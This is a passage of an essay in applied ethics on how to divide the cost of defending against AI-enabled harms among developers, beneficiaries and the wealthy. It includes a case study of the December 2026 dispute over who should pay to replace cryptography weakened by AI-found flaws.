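Under the polluter pays principle, the government collects 300 from A, 200 from B and 100 from C, but D's 150 and E's 250 go unpaid, leaving 400 of the 1,000 cost uncovered. Under the broad version of the beneficiary pays principle, everyone owes a tenth of their gain, because the gains total 10,000. A, B and C together owe only 160, E owes 40 and users owe 800. Under the ability to pay principle, everyone owes 5% of their profit, so B pays 200, C pays 50 and F pays 750.

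A therefore owes 300 under the polluter-pays principle, 90 under the beneficiary-pays principle and nothing under the ability-to-pay principle. Unpaid shares are mainly a problem for the polluter-pays principle. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the government collects the full amount because D and E have no profit it can reach and therefore owe nothing.

### Doing more than one's share

Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers cases where several parties could prevent a harm together and each knows its fair share, but some don't do theirs. For example, some countries might ignore fishing quotas or emissions targets they had agreed on. Philosophers call it "taking up the slack" when others then do more than their share.

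The usual example comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and ten adults stand on the shore, each able to save all ten. Each adult should save one child, but nine walk away. Most people think the last adult should save more than one.

Miller denies that justice requires this. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, he thinks the nine who leave are moral agents, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the way to the water. They remain responsible for the children they abandoned, and it would be wrong to shift that responsibility to the adult who stayed. He accepts that this adult has a humanitarian obligation to help, but not a duty of justice. The difference matters for a tax because, on a common view, governments may enforce duties of justice but should leave generosity to people's consciences. On that view, A, B and C might be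 ungenerous to ignore the missing 400, but the government couldn't make them pay it.

Liam Murphy, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion by treating the duty to help as a duty of the whole group. Each member owes a fair share, which doesn't grow when others fail to do theirs. Murphy allows that some special emergencies may be exceptions, but not emergencies that recur, such as attacks on hospitals.

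Kugelberg and Stemplowska answer with another version of the pond example. Suppose one adult quickly saves all ten children. The other nine adults no longer have to save anybody, so what a person owes depends on what others have done. If other people's efforts can reduce my duty, it's hard to see why their failures can't increase it. They also reject Miller's argument, because we don't normally refuse to help victims on the grounds that a wrongdoer is responsible for their condition. For example, a doctor shouldn't delay treating a patient bitten by a rabid dog just because someone infected the dog on purpose.

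The last adult at the pond still has a reasonable complaint, which Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, directs at the people who left. They wrong both the children they don't save and the adult who has to do their work. On this view, the last adult has a duty to take up at least some of the slack, while the others owe as much as they did before. Anja Karnein, whom Finley follows here, argues that the unfairness doesn't reduce what the rescuer owes the children, though it may increase what the absent adults owe the rescuer. Joe Horton disagrees, and thinks the objection to taking up slack gets stronger as the amount of slack increases. A could use Horton's argument if its bill were about to rise from 300 to 500.

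I find it hard to 

see how any of these views could excuse the missing developers, since all of them leave the debt where it was. If A pays part of E's 250, A has a claim against E for that money. It can't collect today, but E may later want to open an office or sell shares in the country, and the government could make repayment a condition. D still owes its 150 too. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving software away doesn't exempt its developers from the ordinary duty to take care. He compares the idea that it does to the discredited doctrine that charities can't be liable for harm. If a rich company later buys D, the debt should come with it.

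Such claims can be difficult to enforce. In 2013 a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy's navy then ran a programme that, by Finley's figure, rescued some 200,000 people in a year. Italy accepted that it had to rescue people but thought other EU members owed it help with the cost. Critics faulted the EU operation that replaced the programme for concentrating on border control, and thousands of people a year still died or went missing on the crossing. A country that relied on generous AI firms to cover unpaid shares would run a similar risk, because the firms could stop paying.

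Climate philosophers have applied the argument for taking up slack to countries. Hohl and Roser (2011) argue in *Stepping in for the Polluters?* that because dangerous climate change violates human rights, countries that do their part have a reason to make up for those that don't, although other reasons could outweigh it. They grant that this is unfair to the countries that step in. Schwenkenbecher concludes in *Bridging The Emissions Gap* that capable states ought to cut their emissions by more than they would have to if everyone complied, partly because the problem is urgent.

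These arguments depend on what is at stake, whereas a firm's duty to pay its own share mostly doesn't. A owes a bank for the extra fraud checks that A's model made necessary, even if the bank can easily afford them. But the bank's need is not urgent enough to justify charging A for the checks that E's model made necessary. Suppose 150 of the missing 400 would protect hospitals and water plants, and the other 250 banks and online shops. The duty to rescue people in serious danger might justify charging somebody else the 150, but is a poor reason to charge them the 250.

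L. Jonathan Cohen, an earlier critic of taking up slack, worried that people would hold back if they expected more conscientious people to make up the difference. Finley replies that those who hold back would still be doing wrong, but admits that this doesn't show they would resist the temptation. The same temptation arises with AI, because if domestic firms always covered E's share, E's government would have less reason to make E pay. A start-up would also have more reason to release a risky model through a company with no assets. A government can limit the second problem by requiring developers to show, before release, that they could pay.

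### Whether a contributor owes more than a bystander

Unlike the adults at the pond, who didn't push the children in, A, B and C helped create the danger that hospitals face. Murphy's argument covers duties to help, not duties to avoid harm, so A, B and C may not be able to rely on it. In *Climate Justice*, Hohl asks a similar question about whether people who emit greenhouse gases themselves should cut more than their share because others won't cut theirs.

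Once A has paid its 300, it can say that it has settled its debt. It might also claim to be a bystander to D's and E's shares, like F but poorer. Whether this is right depends on how the costs arose.

Some costs are the sum of separate contributions from each firm. Suppose A's, D's and E's models each give the curl volunteers ten extra hours of work a week. If A pays for its ten hours, it has paid for all the extra work its model caused. The volunteers would have had the other twenty hours of work even if A had never existed, so A is no more responsible for them than F is.

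Other costs overlap, such as the 60 spent on the hospital network, which any one of three models would have made necessary. If A, D and E released those models, the Shapley value gives each a share of 20. But A's model alone would have forced the hospital to spend all 60, and A owes only 20 because two other firms share the cost. If those two can't pay, A can hardly claim, as F can, that the unpaid amount has nothing to do with it.

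A could answer that the hospital would have needed the new network anyway because of D's model. This has some force if D released first. If A released first, as frontier firms usually do, the hospital was already in danger when D's model appeared. And if all three developers could avoid paying by citing the others' models, the hospital would have to pay for a danger that any one of them was enough to create.

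American courts draw a similar line under the federal Superfund law on toxic waste. If there is no reasonable way to divide the contamination, one solvent company may have to pay for the whole clean-up. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the main polluter was an insolvent chemical distributor, and two railways had leased it part of the site. The Supreme Court accepted a calculation that put the railways' share at 9%, based on the size of their land, the length of the lease and the chemicals involved. The railways didn't have to pay the distributor's share, so public agencies had to cover most of the bill.

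Much of the spending on defending against AI probably overlaps, because several developers' models reach similar abilities within months of one another and the same patch protects against all of them. The time volunteers spend on extra reports, however, mostly adds up across developers. This is a good argument for making frontier firms cover some, but not all, unpaid shares.

A broader argument would apply to both kinds of cost. Iwaki (2021) uses Miller's theory of remedial responsibility, which concerns who should put a bad situation right, to argue that the world's rich have a stronger responsibility for poverty and ecological damage because they contribute to the system behind these problems and benefit from it. Similarly, A's contribution and gains connect it to the hospital's problem, while F has only its money. But A has already paid for its contribution, so that contribution can't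 easily justify charging it again. It may still make A a better choice than the hospital, which exposed nobody to danger, but it doesn't show that A should pay before richer taxpayers do.

A firm's own share can be larger than it first appears. If D trained its model on answers from A's model, with A's permission, part of D's contribution is also A's. Moving 5 percentage points from D to A would raise A's bill to 350 and reduce the missing amount to 350. This change relies only on the modest claim, because A would be paying for something it helped to do.

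If the chargeable contributors cover the whole missing 400 in proportion to their contributions, A pays 500, B pays 333 and C pays 167, so each pays two thirds more than its own share.

### Polluters first, then the wealthy

Caney combines the polluter-pays and ability-to-pay principles. Polluters pay first for the harm they caused, unless this would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy then pay for what he calls the Remainder, which is the harm from earlier generations' emissions, from natural changes in the climate, and from emissions that poor people legitimately need. Those whose wealth came about unjustly pay a larger share.

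Caney also has a rule for polluters who could not have known about the harm. Suppose that treading on a certain spot hurts people on the other side of the world, and nobody could have guessed this. It would be unfair to charge a walker for the harm, but if the walker made money by treading there, Caney would charge the walker up to that amount. This rule falls between the strict and fault versions of the polluter pays principle. A developer that could not have foreseen the invented bug reports would owe the curl volunteers something for the hours they spent early on, but no more than it had earned. D, which gave its model away and earned nothing, would owe nothing for harm it couldn't have foreseen.

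In the example, A, B and C first pay their own 600. A's lack of profit doesn't excuse it, because the exemption for poverty protects people's standard of living, not a company's training budget. A might have to raise the money from its investors.

It is less clear whether the missing 400 belongs in the Remainder. D resembles a polluter who has died. E still exists and may be rich, and Caney's list doesn't include living polluters who refuse to pay. One reason to leave them out is that a rule for covering their shares may look like permission not to pay. But Caney argues for charging the wealthy because somebody blameless will otherwise bear the cost, and that is as true of E's share as of D's. If the Remainder includes both shares and the government divides it in proportion to profit, B pays another 80, C another 20 and F 300.

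| Rule | A | B | C | F | Users | Left with defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluter pays | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Beneficiary pays | 90 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 800 | 40 |
| Ability to pay | 0 | 200 | 50 | 750 | 0 | 0 |
| Polluter pays, then ability to pay | 300 | 280 | 120 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Polluter pays, then other contributors | 500 | 333 | 167 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ over whether contributing to a danger makes a firm morally responsible for other contributors' unpaid shares. If it does, A owes an extra 200 and F owes nothing. If it doesn't, the missing 400 is a misfortune that people should share according to their means, and F's part is 300. F pays 750 under ability to pay alone but only 300 under the combined rule, because the combined rule also assumes that those who caused a cost should pay before those who can merely afford it.

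A government could combine the last two rules. If half of the missing 400 came from overlapping costs, the contributors could cover that 200 and the wealthy could cover the rest. A would pay 400, B 307, C 143 and F 150. Since it would be odd to single out one furniture company, F's part would in practice come from general taxation. Caney suggests progressive taxes for the Remainder.

Caney's heavier charge on unjustly gained wealth would change these figures. Suppose the government counts B's and C's profits twice when it divides the 400, because both firms left hospitals to pay for some of their risks. B's total rises to 328 and C's to 132, while F's falls to 240. B could object that most of its profit has nothing to do with AI, and there is no particular reason to count profits twice rather than three times.

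An earlier version of Caney's theory, from 2005, includes a duty that may be more useful here. According to *Distributing the burdens of climate change* (Page, 2008), it requires the rich to discourage others from breaking the rules as well as to pay for the results. For example, if B rents computing power to E's business customers, B could refuse to keep renting it to them until E contributed. This pressure would reduce the unpaid share.

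### Starting with ability to pay

Page prefers to separate the choice of payers from the size of their bills. He proposes three steps:

1. Select the parties that have more than enough resources.
2. Divide the cost among them according to how much they benefited.
3. Adjust each bill according to how much the party contributed to the problem.

This produces a strange result for AI firms if profit is the measure of resources. A drops out at the start, although it contributed more than anyone else. F stays in but owes nothing because it gained nothing. Leaving users aside, B and C pay the whole 1,000, although together they created only 30% of the need for defence. Page doesn't say how large the final adjustment should be. If the government averages B and C's shares of the gains with their shares of the contribution, B pays about 690 and C about 310.

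Page designed the method for countries, and its first step protects people who don't have enough to live on. A isn't poor in that sense, since it chose to spend its money on a more capable model. Measuring resources by market value would put A back among the firms that have to pay.

In 2007 the charity Oxfam proposed an index for dividing the cost of climate adaptation that gave equal weight to emissions and ability to pay. A country owed money only if it scored above zero on both. Under that rule, A and F would be exempt, B would pay 733 and C would pay 267. Mintz-Woo warns that combinations with several conditions may leave too few payers to cover the burden, as happens here.

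Page also criticises Oxfam's index for using a threshold on the UN's development score. Portugal's score fell from 0.904 to 0.897 in a year, which would have taken it from paying a full share to paying nothing. An AI firm could deliberately drop below a similar threshold by bringing forward a large purchase of chips. Measuring its resources over several years would make this harder.

He also objects that Oxfam never explained why the two factors should count equally. Greenhouse Development Rights, a rival scheme that he considers the most promising, gives 60% of the weight to ability and 40% to responsibility, again with little explanation. The choice of weights can greatly change what each firm pays. If the government charged all four domestic firms by a weighted average of their shares of contribution and profit, A would pay 250 and F 375 with equal weights, but A would pay 200 and F 450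 with the 60/40 split.

Page makes the same complaint about Caney's 2005 theory, which had no weights or order of priority for its principles. Caney's 2010 version largely avoids the problem, because polluters pay first and the wealthy pay only what is left. A government using this version would still have to measure contributions, but wouldn't have to decide how to weigh them against profits.

### When polluters also receive

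Under the rule that Mintz-Woo calls "polluter pays, then receives", polluters who have compensated everyone they harmed can collect other people's passive gains. For example, if warming improves the grapes on an existing vineyard in Oregon, the owner should pass the value of the improvement to those polluters.

Mintz-Woo supports the second half of the rule by comparing emitters to an inventor who finds a cheap way to train many more medical experts. Society might reasonably pay the inventor something extra for the benefits to patients, even if the invention has already made a lot of money. He also expects emitters to accept a large charge more readily if it comes with a small reward.

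Suppose fear of AI-enabled attacks gives traditional security companies a windfall of 100. After paying its 300, A could claim 30 of the windfall, which would reduce its net cost to 270. B could claim 20 and C 10. D and E have not paid, so they have no claim to the other 40. It seems best to give that money to the hospitals, which would reduce the unpaid amount from 400 to 360.

The rule does little else for unpaid shares. Where nobody gains a windfall, it works much like the polluter pays principle. It also gives A no reason to pay for E, since a firm that pays for its own effects already faces the right incentive. Charging A for E's effects would improve incentives only if A could influence what E does.

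### Making rivals guarantors

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks frontier firms can influence one another. Under his proposal, if one causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the others must cover the rest in proportion to how risky each is. Suppose firm C causes damage of 1,000 and can pay only 400. If firm A is three times as risky as firm B, A pays 450 of the remaining 600 and B pays 150.

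Friedman bases his proposal on the insurance guaranty association. When an American insurer fails, an association of its rivals in the state pays its policyholders' claims, usually up to a limit. He hopes that firms with a stake in one another's mistakes would watch one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. They might also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do. Since competition law can restrict agreements between rivals, he suggests an explicit exemption.

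Tsalidis gives a related justification for liability in the model bill on catastrophic harm, arguing that no single victim or deployer could absorb or insure damage on that scale. Often no single developer could either. But the model bill divides the cost only among developers in the chain that led to the harmful model, so each payer had some part in it. Under Friedman's scheme, A would pay for C's catastrophe even if A had nothing to do with C's model.

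The justification is mainly about incentives, and it is strongest for future releases, because A may be able to discourage C from releasing a dangerous model next year but can't influence a release that has already happened. There is also a fairness argument, which is that a firm has less reason to complain about paying if it entered a dangerous industry knowing that it would have to guarantee its rivals, especially if they guarantee it in return. Neither argument supports an unexpected bill for D's old model.

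Even the whole industry might not be able to pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI were together worth less than $6 trillion on the 2026 figures given earlier, and a catastrophe would reduce their value just when victims needed the money. The scheme would help most when one firm could not pay for the harm but all of them together could.

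The measure of risk is another weakness. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue, which mostly measure a firm's size rather than the danger of its models.

A firm may also take more risks if its rivals will cover the damage. Friedman mainly answers that the rivals would pay only after the responsible firm had spent everything it could. He would consider exceptions, for instance if a bankrupt firm's technology might fall into worse hands, and the rivals' money could then be a loan. But a developer like D has no assets to lose or to repay a loan with, so its rivals would have to pay from the start.

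The rule also leaves the original problem with bankruptcy partly unsolved. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer chooses the more dangerous of two releases because a disaster from either would bankrupt it. That is still true if its rivals have to pay the excess. The rivals have a reason to object, but they may not know about the release in time, and the developer is unlikely to show them its secret model. Ramakrishnan would give government institutions or independent experts the power to investigate and reduce such risks in advance.

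Friedman's scheme also does not cover most of the missing 400. It applies only after a court has found a firm liable for a catastrophe, and he accepts that it would have little effect if courts rarely found firms liable. A hospital that patches its network in time has no such judgment to rely on. Domestic firms would also have little power to supervise E before it caused a catastrophe, and if a domestic firm caused one, a domestic court might be unable to make E pay.

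An open-weight developer such as D neither pays nor triggers payments by others if it stays outside the scheme. If it joins, its rivals become guarantors for a model that nobody can monitor or recall after release. They would have good reason to insist that D buy insurance or set money aside before publishing the weights, and a government could make that a condition of membership. That requirement might stop some small developers from publishing capable models, including ones that defenders would have found useful.

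## Who should pay to replace weakened encryption

In December 2026 two British politicians demanded that large technology firms pay to replace much of the world's encryption. The dispute is a good test of how far each principle applies because it involves named firms and a few published costs.

### The events of December 2026

Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, could solve some of these problems, though nobody is known to have built one. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which experts expect to be too hard for both kinds of computer.

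On 2 December NSA, the American codebreaking agency that also helps protect government secrets, told the owners of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. It cited quantum computers and, as a new reason, AI companies' disclosure of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that day that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued their own statement supporting a faster switch.

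OpenAI and Anthropic gave more details in a statement they both posted on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and that the new post-quantum standards did not share them.

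Few people know what the models found. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the attacks break them or only weaken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the attack targets 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common kind of public-key cryptography, and that an ordinary computer could probably carry it out. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin,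 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

In *Big Tech's Protection Racket*, also published on 5 December, the Liberal Democrat politicians Davey and Collins (2026) call on governments to demand together that the eight firms, not taxpayers or ordinary businesses, pay for organisations' upgrades. They compare the firms to people who fitted the locks on your doors, now give out tools that could break them, and offer to sell you stronger ones.

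### What the switch costs

The White House budget office's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (OMB, 2024), the usual source for the cost, estimates that moving the federal government's priority systems to new encryption between 2025 and 2035 would cost $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars. OMB calls this figure a "rough order of magnitude". It leaves out national security systems, state governments, companies and hospitals, so the cost to the whole country must be much higher. According to MeriTalk, a large part of the money would replace old technology that can't run the new encryption.

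Britain has no comparable figure. Davey and Collins quote a minister who recently admitted that there is "not yet a central estimate" for government systems, and the NCSC, which warned that the total cost of migration "could be significant".

Most people will get the new encryption through ordinary software updates, as Davey and Collins accept. The expensive cases are devices with built-in cryptography that is hard to change, such as a railway line controller that an engineer may have to visit and replace. The R Street Institute's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in the United States* adds that critical infrastructure is often privately owned and that its owners differ widely in skill and money. A rural water company may need the same upgrade as a national bank without having a department like the bank's to carry it out.

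### Creating, finding and publishing a flaw

The comparison with locksmiths lumps together eight firms with different roles. Apple and Microsoft have supplied a great deal of the world's encryption, but nobody has publicly said that either firm found these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI found them, but the affected methods are probably decades older than either company. A reader commenting on Davey and Collins's article pointed out that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography predate Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI also say that they have kept the tools to themselves.

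Finding a flaw seems very different from creating one. Suppose an engineer discovers that bridges built to an old design can collapse in a strong wind, and a town then spends a lot of money on steel braces for its bridge. She caused the spending in the sense that the town would not have done it this year without her report, but the bridge was already dangerous, and nobody would expect her to pay for the braces.

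Wind can bring down the bridge whether or not anyone knows about the flaw, but a weakness in encryption does no harm until somebody learns how to use it. If nobody else would ever have found this weakness, everyone's data was safe in practice, and the labs created a danger by discovering a method that could leak. So even if the companies are right that the weaknesses have always existed, they haven't shown that they contributed nothing to the danger.

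The answer depends on who else would have found the weaknesses, and when. Let $p$ be the chance that an attacker would have found and used them before the planned switch if the labs had never looked. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker does so before the hurried switch now that the labs have looked. If such an attack would do damage $L$ and hurrying costs an extra $H$, the discovery leaves defenders better off overall when

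$$(p-q)L > H$$

With invented figures of 10% for $p$, 2% for $q$ and $50 billion for $L$, the discovery prevents $4 billion of expected damage, so it is a net benefit if hurrying costs less than that. If $p$ were only 1%, the discovery would have made things worse even if hurrying were free.

OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that $p$ is high when they write that "American labs are not the only research labs". Their experience supports this, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. Mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades, so the most likely reason for two discoveries so close together is that AI models had become good enough to make them. Developers who improve this ability may therefore contribute in another way, by raising $p$ for everyone as their rivals copy what works.

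On this view the labs might owe something for building capable models, even if they owe nothing for looking. Any other developer whose models could find the same attack might owe something too, including foreign developers and publishers of open weights that signed neither statement. The labs add little to the risk while their models remain unreleased, because attackers can't use the models without access. They would add more if they sold a model that could rediscover the attack for any customer. Both companies say they are strengthening safeguards to prevent this.

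If a lab published a working attack on the world's most common elliptic curve before warning anyone, it would enable harm by giving criminals substantial help that they could not easily get elsewhere. Under the polluter-pays principle, the lab should pay for the resulting emergency, including engineers' overtime and the cost of failed systems.

Anthropic's published attacks were much less dangerous than that. In July 2026 it released two that its Claude Mythos model had produced, which Green (2026) discusses in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. One was against a signature scheme called HAWK, and the other was against a reduced version of the standard cipher AES, which researchers use to study the full version's safety margin. The full version remained safe, so thieves could not use the second attack. Anthropic also published papers on 30 November about lattices,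 the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack in these papers would need astronomical quantum resources to threaten today's systems. A publisher therefore contributes to harm only if people rely on what the attack breaks and have had no time to replace it.

Secrecy also has costs. If Valsorda is right, RSA or a larger elliptic curve might serve as a stopgap, giving some companies more time. A company that can't find out whether he is right may replace everything at once. Soghoian (2026) fears in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic will lead to a rapid upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000. The labs consulted the US government about what to disclose, so the government shares responsibility for any money people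 waste because they lack information.

Some of the waste may be due to alarm raised by people outside OpenAI. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, told everyone to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called Prince's initial post "grotesquely irresponsible", as Young (2026) reports in *Eight tech giants urge encryption upgrade after NSA warning on AI*. Prince later added that there was still time. If a firm overspends because of a social media post, it has a weak case for recovering the money from OpenAI.

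Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it had found them years ago and kept them secret so that it could read other people's messages, the American government would be a polluter, because an earlier warning could have prevented the rush. There is no public evidence that the NSA did this.

### The cost of haste

Even a developer that fully counts as a polluter would not owe the whole cost of the switch, because quantum computers had already made it necessary. Cloudflare's *The White House's post-quantum executive order is an important milestone* describes American guidance from 2024 under which organisations should start abandoning RSA and elliptic curves by 2030 and stop using them by 2035. In April 2026 Cloudflare brought its own target forward to 2029 after breakthroughs at Google and Oratomic. President Trump signed an order in June to speed up the national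 transition. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions a 1 January deadline for national security systems, which was set before the warning. American and British authorities were aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

At most, then, the AI discoveries are responsible for the cost of switching sooner. Paying a bill early is expensive because the payer loses the interest it could have earned in the meantime. Suppose the US government had planned to pay the whole $7.1 billion eight years from now, and pays it one year from now instead. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the extra cost in today's money is

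$$\$7.1\text{ billion} \times \left(\frac{1}{1.03}-\frac{1}{1.03^{8}}\right) \approx \$1.3\text{ billion}$$

This is about 18% of the bill and probably an overestimate, because no sensible government would leave all the spending to the final year. If the government had planned to spread the spending evenly over the eight years, paying it all in the first year would cost only about $0.7 billion more.

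Neither sum includes the extra cost of rushing. Contractors charge more when every customer wants them at once, hurried changes cause failures, and owners throw away machines that would have worked for years more. The table adds an invented premium of 20% to the price of the work.

| Original plan | Extra cost without a premium | Extra cost with a 20% premium |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the eighth year | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
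| Equal amounts over eight years | $0.7 billion | $2.0 billion |

The extra cost of rushing the migration matters more than the interest on money spent earlier. Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one, but nobody has published an estimate of the difference. The extra cost may be modest for organisations that keep to a steady pace. Young reports that the NCSC did not change its dates after the NSA's warning, and still asks for an initial plan by 2028, the most urgent steps by 2031 and completion by 2035. Acting sooner can also save money. For example, a hospital that buys a scanner in 2027 with outdated encryption built in may have to replace it early, and the warning could prevent that purchase.

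Quantum research also adds to the urgency, and it had shortened the timetable before anyone mentioned the AI discoveries. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a quantum computer could break RSA, yet hardly anyone thinks he should pay for new encryption. This suggests that discovering an attack is not enough to make someone responsible for the cost of the defence. If it were, Google would also owe money for its quantum work.

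Suppose a court nonetheless charged the labs for half of the $2.0 billion and attributed the other half to quantum computing. If either lab's discovery would have prompted the same warning, the Shapley value splits the $1.0 billion equally, so each lab owes $0.5 billion, or 7% of the federal bill. Davey and Collins want the eight firms to pay the entire federal bill and everyone else's bills as well.

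### Firms that sell the upgrades

Davey and Collins have a better argument when they point out that many of these firms sell the cloud services, devices and security tools that others will buy to upgrade. The comparison with a protection racket is still unfair, because Microsoft can't remove a mathematical weakness in return for payment the way a gangster can call off an arson. The post-quantum standards are also public, and free software such as Valsorda's library can help people adopt them without buying anything from the eight firms. But a business that already rents its computers from Amazon will probably take whatever upgrade Amazon offers.

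Under the broad version of the beneficiary pays principle, these sellers owe something for what they gained from the discoveries. But they would have sold most of the upgrades anyway, so they gain mainly by making the sales sooner. At a 20% profit margin, the whole $7.1 billion in sales would earn them $1.42 billion. Receiving that profit in one year instead of eight is worth 18% of it, or about $0.26 billion. Because the principle caps what beneficiaries owe at what they gained, most of the $1.3 billion cost of haste would remain unpaid.

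The sum is much larger if the sellers raise their prices because frightened customers can't wait. A 20% premium on $7.1 billion adds $1.42 billion, all of it profit if the sellers' costs haven't risen. In Mintz-Woo and Leroux's terms this would be a passive gain, so a charge on it would do little to discourage people from making remedies. A government could also discourage such increases by publishing what it pays each supplier.

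The beneficiaries don't match Davey and Collins's list of eight. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell AI models, and they must pay to migrate their own systems, which they are bringing forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Encryption companies that signed nothing may gain more. Duality Technologies, which Goldwasser co-founded, sells products that let people compute with data while it stays encrypted. If frightened customers buy more of them, the beneficiary-pays principle would apply to Duality as much as to Oracle.

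### The firms' wealth

Davey and Collins also say that the technology giants are "more than wealthy enough already". Several plainly are, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. But wealth alone is no reason to charge them before equally rich oil companies.

The ability-to-pay principle does support a weaker version of the demand, that a struggling hospital shouldn't have to buy its own replacement equipment. A British government could pay for it from taxes on high incomes and large fortunes. Davey and Collins present this as making taxpayers pay instead of the giants, but those taxpayers would include the shareholders of British banks, which depend on encryption for almost everything they do. General taxation would also be easier to arrange than charging the eight firms. They are all American, so Britain would have to either tax their British sales or reach an agreement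 with a US government that has just praised them for their help.

Under a rule that charges polluters first and the wealthy second, the labs would therefore pay at most part of the added cost of rushing the switch to new encryption. System owners and taxpayers would pay for the planned switch itself.

### Discouraging disclosure

Even a small charge on the labs could be a mistake if it discouraged them from reporting weaknesses. Software makers, by contrast, have traditionally paid outsiders for reporting flaws, as curl did until early 2026. If a lab must pay $0.5 billion whenever it reports a weakness, its managers may tell nobody or stop looking.

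Goldwasser argues that attacks give people reason to trust cryptography, since a method that experts have tried and failed to break is safer than an untested one. She wants researchers to disclose dangerous findings carefully but not to slow their research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. Her company has an interest in public confidence in encryption, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest, since a foreign intelligence service could find a weakness that OpenAI chose not to look for.

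The charge could instead depend on how a firm acted. Suppose a firm owes $r$ if it reports a weakness. If it stays silent, there is a chance $d$ that the silence comes to light, and it then owes $F$. A firm that cares only about money will report when

$$r < dF$$

If a firm must pay $20 million when it reports a weakness, and one in ten firms that stay silent is caught, the penalty for silence must exceed $200 million to make reporting the less expensive choice. If reporting is free, any penalty is enough. This is a strong reason to charge firms that report promptly little or nothing.

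The formula doesn't deal with a firm that avoids testing so that it has nothing to report. A government could require developers to test a model's ability to break encryption before release, and treat a firm that skipped the test as if it had known the result. The charges might then look like this:

| What the firm does | What it owes |
|---|---|
| Tests, reports promptly and guards the findings | Little or nothing |
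| Finds a weakness and hides it | The avoidable cost of haste, losses that a warning would have prevented, and a penalty |
| Publishes a working attack before users can respond | The cost of haste and a share of the losses |
| Releases a model that can find the attack for anyone | A share of both, alongside other developers that do the same |

A prompt report reduces the damage, so the polluter-pays principle itself allows a large deduction. The first row may still seem too generous to someone who thinks a knowing contributor should pay even if it behaved impeccably, because the water company has to replace its controllers early and OpenAI's good conduct doesn't pay for them. If the deduction leaves a gap, taxpayers can fill it at a lower cost than they would pay for a weakness that nobody reported.

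By their own account, OpenAI and Anthropic belong in the first row. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check. An independent auditor could examine the dates in confidence. Whom they told may also matter. They reported to the US government, whose codebreakers could use the weaknesses against other countries until those countries finish upgrading, and the NCSC learned of them from the NSA. An American hospital can reasonably regard this as responsible disclosure, but a hospital in Brazil has less reason to, and has a better claim to some help paying for its upgrade.
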